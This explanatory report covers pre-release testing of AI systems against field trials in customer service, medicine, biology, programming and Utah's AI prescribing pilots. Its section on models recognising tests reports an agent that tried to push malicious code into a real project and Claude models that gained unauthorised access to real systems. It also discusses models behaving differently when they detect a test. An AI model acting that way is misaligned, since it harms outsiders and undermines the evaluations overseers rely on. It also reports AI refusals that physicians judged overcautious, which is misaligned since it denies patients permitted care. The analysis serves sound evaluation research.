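Some benchmarks also use a language model to judge the conversation. Zhou and colleagues asked both the volunteers and GPT-5.1 to rate the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the volunteers' by 55% of the scale's range for human-likeness and by 18% for overall score. It was slightly stricter than the volunteers about whether the agent had completed the task.

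The results of the automatic database check also differed from the volunteers' judgements. The volunteers rated 71% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either can be wrong, because a customer may not notice that the agent broke a company rule, and the check may reject a solution that suits the customer. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund can also pass the check but disappoint the customer.

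### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, so the average simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50%.

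With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about 5 points less than with simulated customers. The gap was small because the errors at different levels of difficulty partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The average error across the six levels was 15.1 points.

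Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 15% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 44% of the time, so some tasks with a simulated success rate of 0% were still possible. If tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five attempts would average 14% in a new run, and tasks with five successes would average 86%. Repeating the test with the same simulator would then show an average error of about 9 points. The same bias raises the estimate of a winning plan in the optimiser's curse.

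However, selection cannot explain the whole difference. Under the same assumption, tasks with three successes in five would average 57% in a new run, well above the 39% seen with people. Selection also cannot easily explain the differences between groups, because they all attempted tasks from the same set.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Success with people | Average error of the simulation, in percentage points |
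|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but with 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the differences between countries, and a test with a single simulated customer would not have shown it.

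Scores also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator could mistake that 9-point rise for an improvement in the agent.

Neither study shows whether simulated users would lead a developer to choose the wrong agent, because each tested only one agent with people. Suppose one agent asks careful questions and another assumes customers have told it everything. With simulated customers who volunteer every detail, the first might succeed 76% of the time and the second 78%. With people who leave details out, the figures might be 70% and 55%. The first agent's advantage would be −2 points in simulation and 15 in the field, a sim-to-field gap of −17. If both agents instead scored 10 points lower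 with people, the benchmark would overstate both scores but still rank the agents correctly.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

The largest drop occurred when members of the public used language models for medical advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a randomised study with 1,298 participants and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them prepared descriptions of the scenarios. When participants described the problem in conversation, the rate was below 34.5%, at least 60 percentage points lower.

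*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models had enough medical knowledge but did not ask for missing details. A prepared description may mention a stiff neck alongside a headache, while a patient may leave it out, not realising that it matters. Training a model to continue a text does not necessarily train it to identify what the text leaves out. Better medical knowledge alone would not fix this, but a model trained to ask questions might do much better.

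Whether the chatbots helped depends on how people without a chatbot would have done on the same scenarios, which these two percentages don't measure. If those people had identified the condition 20% of the time, 34% would be a substantial improvement, despite the large drop from the test score.

Users with medical training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave 34 of 68 students access to a language model while they worked through set cases. Students with the model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students probably knew which facts to give the model, and the set cases meant they didn't have to get those facts from a patient. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can help people with some medical training, but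 weaker evidence about its effect in a clinic.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models have also outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. This raised the concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off. The others could use only the internet.

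The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial contradicts the predicted gain of 15 percentage points. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points worse with a model to 7 points better. The evidence against the predicted relative gain is weaker. The forecasters expected models to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that models doubled a very small chance of success.

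Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and participants with models were more likely to reach all but one of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

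Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstated the benefit because experts write the questions and know how to judge the answers. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not have been enough.

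The result applies to mid-2025 models and novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the greatest risk from leading models, because both the models and people's skill in using them were changing quickly.

### Programmers with and without AI

In programming, such a result can quickly become out of date. In summer 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). AI tools reduced the time they needed by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide.

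METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

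The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average, so they may have had less to gain from AI than Google's engineers did on an assigned task. The trial was also small, and its confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI ran from 2% to 39%.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer AI tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 others. METR (2026) reports that the tools appear to save time.

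| Programmers | AI tools | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others of the same length. The average saving is 24%, but if the programmer withholds the last two tasks, the trial measures only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened the selection bias.

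METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, people could not withhold the work on which AI helps most. But the pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it does not measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

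Faster programming may produce a smaller gain in finished products than in code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of software they released grew by less. Lines of code are easy to count, but they are a proxy for usable software.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

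Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides a more favourable example. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer makes every decision. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice, and red if the officer must read a warning before continuing.

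In early 2025, Penda randomly gave about half its officers access to the AI assistant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the records of a random sample. Officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the published figures, the assistant prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

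Achieving this took much more than choosing a capable model. Officers had to click a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the system to run automatically whenever an officer finished a section of the notes. Early tests produced too many red warnings, so the team adjusted the thresholds. The system also became too slow when many officers used it at the same time, and engineers had to cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

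Even then, officers often ignored the warnings. During the first month, those with access to the system resolved only slightly more of the serious problems than those without. Penda responded by coaching officers, choosing respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the system, and showing officers how often they acted on warnings compared with their peers. It also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because advice was of little use once the patient had gone to the pharmacy. The benefit grew after this campaign began, although technical improvements and officers' practice with the system may have contributed.

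The size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and helped write the paper. The doctors also judged the visits from written records, which the assistant might have improved more than the care itself. Their ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer, so a study that relied only on the model's ratings would have reported a much larger benefit.

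### Better decisions and patients' recovery

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second randomised trial at Penda, which measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Expert reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better when officers had the assistant, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those patients, compared with 2.0% of patients treated without it.

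After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the assistant even though its raw failure rate was higher. The two results can differ in this way when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose treatment fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 4% at another, and the assistant reduces both rates by a fifth. If 60% of the assistant's patients attend the second clinic but only 40% of the other patients do, the overall failure rates are 2.24% with the assistant and 2.20% without it. In the trial, one clinic supplied 23% of the assistant's patients and 9% of the others.

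Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the assistant prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to 1 added. The adjusted result is compatible with a useful benefit or a slight harm. By the calculation used for earlier trials, this trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the odds ratio was about 0.62 or lower. Reliably detecting a modest change in rarer outcomes, such as deaths, could take more than 100,000 patients.

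Incomplete use may have reduced the benefit. Expert reviewers considered 92% of a sample of red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly. The trial added no incentives to use the assistant. Penda also had an unusually strong programme for improving care before the trial. Adherence to national guidelines had risen from 40% to over 90% within a year after Penda introduced a system of fixed rules alongside other improvements. Clinics with weaker care might gain more from the assistant, but they might also struggle to introduce it as thoroughly.

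### Using language models to predict social experiments

Researchers have also tried using language models to predict how people would respond to a policy or message. A model receives a description of a person and an experiment, then answers as that person might. The predicted effect is the difference between its answers with and without the policy or message.

Simulating people with AI can work well for surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a 2024 test by Hewitt and colleagues that used GPT-4 to predict the results of experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and did at least as well as human forecasts. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments that could not have been in the model's training data, so GPT-4 was not simply recalling the results.

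But the correlation was low for field experiments and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women. People in a survey experiment read a message and answer immediately, which is close to what the model does. People in the field may miss the message, forget it, or agree with it and do nothing. Low accuracy on group differences is a particular problem for targeting, which depends on knowing who would benefit most.

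Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report a more encouraging 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Predictions were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78% is less impressive if most of the experiments had similar results. For example, if the treatment had worked in 70% of them, always predicting success would be right 70% of the time. The training data may also have included reports of some of the experiments.

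Even a high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. If four messages raise vaccination by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times the true effect. A health department could use the model to choose the best message, but not to decide whether that message is worth its cost.

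*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a model's realistic answers don't show it can predict the effect of an intervention. For example, 60% of people might accept a vaccine without a message and 62% with one. A model that predicts 61% and 69% is within 7 points both times and might look realistic, but it predicts an effect of 8 points when the true effect is 2.

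When a department uses the predictions to choose among many options, the optimiser's curse adds to these errors. Suppose ten messages have true effects that average 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's predictions have the same average and spread. If both follow a normal distribution, the message with the highest prediction has a predicted effect of about 3.5 points, whatever the correlation between predicted and true effects.

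| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Winner's predicted effect | Winner's true effect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.30 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

If the correlation in the field were as high as in surveys, the model would be very useful for choosing a message. If it were only 0.30, a figure chosen here for illustration, the model would still do better than picking at random, but two-thirds of the winner's predicted lead would disappear in the field. Simulating more people would not help, as with synthetic networks.

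To simulate a trial of a seeding algorithm, a language model would also have to predict who talks to whom, how many contacts a person needs before acting, and whether the people chosen as seeds turn up for training. Predicting survey answers well is little evidence that a model can do any of this. Language models could help researchers decide which messages or methods to try first, but simulation cannot yet replace comparing them in trials with real people.

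## What the field evidence implies for testing AI systems before release

Developers who test an AI system before release usually want to conclude that it will help its users, or at least not harm them. Either conclusion assumes that a system that does well in tests will also do well in real use. The field trials give reasons to doubt that assumption, but most of them tested seeding rules, risk scores and call lists. Language models differ from those systems in ways that make some tests more reliable and others less reliable.

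### How the five causes carry over

Developers often compare many versions of a model and release the one with the best score, which repeats the optimiser's curse. Suppose 20 versions would each succeed at 80% of real tasks, and the benchmark has 500 tasks. Each score would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best version would score about 83.3% on average. Versions of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the excess over 80% would be half as large. Scoring the chosen version on new tasks removes this bias.

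Selecting versions by their test results does more harm when the test decides whether a system is safe enough to release. If a team tries ten equally unsafe versions, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing by luck, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass.

A test can also have the wrong form, as when simulated customers volunteer every detail, or it can measure a proxy, such as lines of code instead of usable software.

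People and institutions adapt after release, sometimes in ways that cancel an improvement. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 5% of cases and the doctors who check its work catch 80% of them, so uncaught errors affect 1% of patients. A new version makes errors in 3% of cases, but the doctors come to trust it and catch only half. Uncaught errors now affect 1.5% of patients, although the new version would do better in every test of the software alone.

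Delivery depends on staff and incentives, as it did in the Nairobi clinics, and software tests leave these out. Ordinary tests may also leave out misuse. Utah allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they deliberately attacked the system. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users, so a test with only typical users might have missed the vulnerabilities.

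### Replaying real conversations

The Malawi trial followed farmers for three years, but a company with a widely used chatbot can randomly give a new version to a million users, keep another million on the old one and compare the results within days. If half the users would succeed with the old version, this comparison can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 13 points in the earlier example with nine villages per method. However, the outcomes available this quickly are mostly proxies, such as whether users rate an answer highly or come back the next day.

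Developers can also test a new model on real conversations before releasing it to anyone. They take a past conversation, remove one of the old model's replies and everything after it, and have the new model write that reply instead. People or another model then grade the new reply. The users' messages are real, so they can be short, vague or impatient in ways that simulated users often fail to reproduce.

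Testing a new model against recorded conversations works best for a single reply. If the new model asks a question where the old one gave an answer, the record does not include the user's response to that question. Suppose the new model's reply is close enough to the old one for the user's next message to make sense 80% of the time. After five replies, only 33% of conversations would still match the record, and after ten, only 11%. Inverse probability weighting also runs short of matching cases as conversations get longer.

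Past conversations also come only from people who used the old model, for things they thought it could do. If a new model can control a computer for hours, old chats provide little evidence about how people will use that ability. An agent's actions are also harder to replay than a chat, because the developer cannot let the agent send a real customer the same email again and must simulate the result.

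Developers can correct a language model within days, whereas a village programme cannot easily replace people it has already trained as seeds. But each correction changes the model, so developers need to repeat at least some of their tests.

### Claims of benefit and claims of safety

A claim of benefit is usually about an average compared with a baseline, such as how many more patients recover with an AI assistant than without one. Simulations tend to overstate such benefits, with exceptions such as the first HIV pilots in Los Angeles. A claim of safety is often about rare events, and a test can show that a harm is possible much more easily than it can rule the harm out.

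If a harm occurs with probability q each time someone uses a system, a test of n independent uses will miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. This is about 5% when q is 3/n, so a test of 1,000 conversations with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the test will miss it 99% of the time. At that rate, a system that has ten million conversations a day would cause about 100 harmful ones.

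Testers are more likely to find rare failures if they try to provoke them instead of sampling ordinary use. They can imitate an attacker, remove safeguards or put the model under pressure. If this raises the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly find the failure. The result shows that the failure can happen, but the rate of 1 in 100 applies only to the conditions of the test.

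Safety tests can also exaggerate a danger. Written tests may overstate how much an AI system would help someone who wants to misuse it, for the same reasons that they overstate other benefits. They seem to have done so before the biology trial with novices.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. AISI considers the second a much harder scientific problem and says its methods are still at an early stage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases. This is some evidence against frequent sabotage in similar situations, but weaker evidence against rare sabotage or sabotage in situations they did not think of.

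Limiting what a system can do often provides the strongest evidence that a particular harm cannot happen. A program that can choose only from a fixed list of skin creams cannot prescribe an opioid, however strange the conversation, though it could still choose the wrong cream.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently in a test because the text it receives can contain signs that the situation is artificial, such as an implausible company name. Farmers in a trial may also behave differently because researchers are watching, but a seeding algorithm does not.

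Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, it will misbehave in 1% of them. If a newer model with the same tendencies recognises 90%, it will misbehave in only 0.2%. The newer model seems five times safer, even though both would misbehave equally often in real use. Running more tests would only measure the misleading 0.2% more precisely.

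An incident in AISI's own testing shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. In July 2026 AISI set AI agents cybersecurity challenges, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, records 19 instances in 122 attempts where agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its written reasoning, the agent treated the website as real but its developers as part of the test.

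AISI's *Incident Report* treats this as evidence that such behaviour is possible, but leaves open how likely it is outside tests. The conditions were unusual because AISI had removed the filters and had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI thinks this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

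AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The model may not have treated the statement as true, or its behaviour may not have depended on whether the target was real. In the second case, its conduct in the test would be a better guide to its conduct elsewhere. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it.

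Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. Better training, recognition of the test, or both could explain the drop in attacks. Counting how often a model mentions a test does not settle the question, because a model might respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes separate incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet. If a model behaves more recklessly when it believes that nobody can be hurt, a test may overstate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use, and the test may cause real harm if it is not properly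 isolated.

### What tests before release do well

Tests before release are good at finding common failures. If a system fails in 5% of ordinary conversations, a test of 100 conversations has a 99.4% chance of including at least one failure. Finding the problem this way does far less harm than finding it among patients.

A test can also rank systems correctly even when it scores them too high, although the studies of simulated customers could not show how often this happens. A developer with 20 candidates cannot run a field trial of each, so a test that removes the worst 15 is useful even if it cannot reliably rank the other five.

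Testers can also keep the records and search them when a new concern arises. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. It is also adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests.

### Utah's staged release of an AI prescriber

Staged release resembles a pilot followed by a trial in other fields. A few people first use the system under close supervision. If the results are good enough, the developer expands access and reduces supervision.

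In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. Physicians then review the system's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot lasts a year, and the system chooses among approved treatments using photographs of the face and structured medical data.

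The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription, but less frequent checks later, including monthly samples of at least 10% in the third stage. To advance, a system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a rule that excludes pregnant patients. After a severe adverse event, the system returns to full review by physicians.

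The table gives the chance that each stage would include at least one harmful prescription, for three possible rates of harm. It assumes one prescription per patient and a third stage in which physicians check 10% of 10,000 further patients.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Harm in 1 of 100 | Harm in 1 of 1,000 | Harm in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100, before issue | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Next 400, after issue | 98% | 33% | 4% |
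| Sample of 1,000 from the next 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

The first two stages should therefore find common errors but could easily miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. In the third stage, about ten of the 10,000 patients would suffer it, and the sample would include one of them on average. Reports from patients and pharmacists would have to reveal the others.

These figures also depend on the reviewing physician recognising every harmful prescription. A physician who sees the same photograph and patient answers as the AI system cannot notice what the patient left out. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, both may approve the same unsuitable cream and be counted as agreeing. Following up with patients some weeks later would find problems that reviewing the paperwork cannot.

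It is hard to tell from a small sample whether a system meets the 95% threshold. A system whose true agreement rate was 93% would have a 29% chance of passing if tested on 100 prescriptions, but only about a 4% chance if tested on 500. The state refers to "hundreds of cases", which would be a more demanding test than the first 100 patients alone could provide.

### What agreement with physicians can show

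Before Doctronic's pilot launched, a company study found that the AI system's treatment plans matched clinicians' 99% of the time, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) notes that these were urgent-care cases, not prescription renewals. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 8-point drop does not measure a sim-to-field gap, because the tasks were different and neither figure has a baseline.

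Doctronic reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second physician saw just the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

The system refused 28% of renewal requests, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, physicians questioned about six renewals and nine refusals. The company can adjust the system to approve more requests, but the adjusted version might also approve more renewals that it should refuse, and the 91% figure would not apply to it.

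Slides from the State of Utah indicate that physicians agreed with the AI system about as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but agreement rates can miss mistaken habits that doctors share, and they count a disagreement over two equally good treatments the same as a dangerous error. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that such a system is safe to use independently.

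Combining all drugs in one figure can hide a problem with a few of them. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. A group of drugs that made up 5% of prescriptions would have accounted for only about 12 of them. Utah later changed the rule so that each group needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance.

Utah may soon make rules for clinical AI in general. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, published in November, that classifies systems by what they do before a clinician decides. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. The reviews in the second and third stages of the Nolla pilot would not meet that definition, although they can still provide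 evidence about the system.

None of the three stages measures whether patients are better off. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. A randomised trial of the acne system could offer some people the app and others the usual route to a doctor, then compare their skin after three months. If 60% would improve by the usual route and 70% with the app, the trial would need about 350 people in each group, which is more than the first two stages of the pilot will include altogether.
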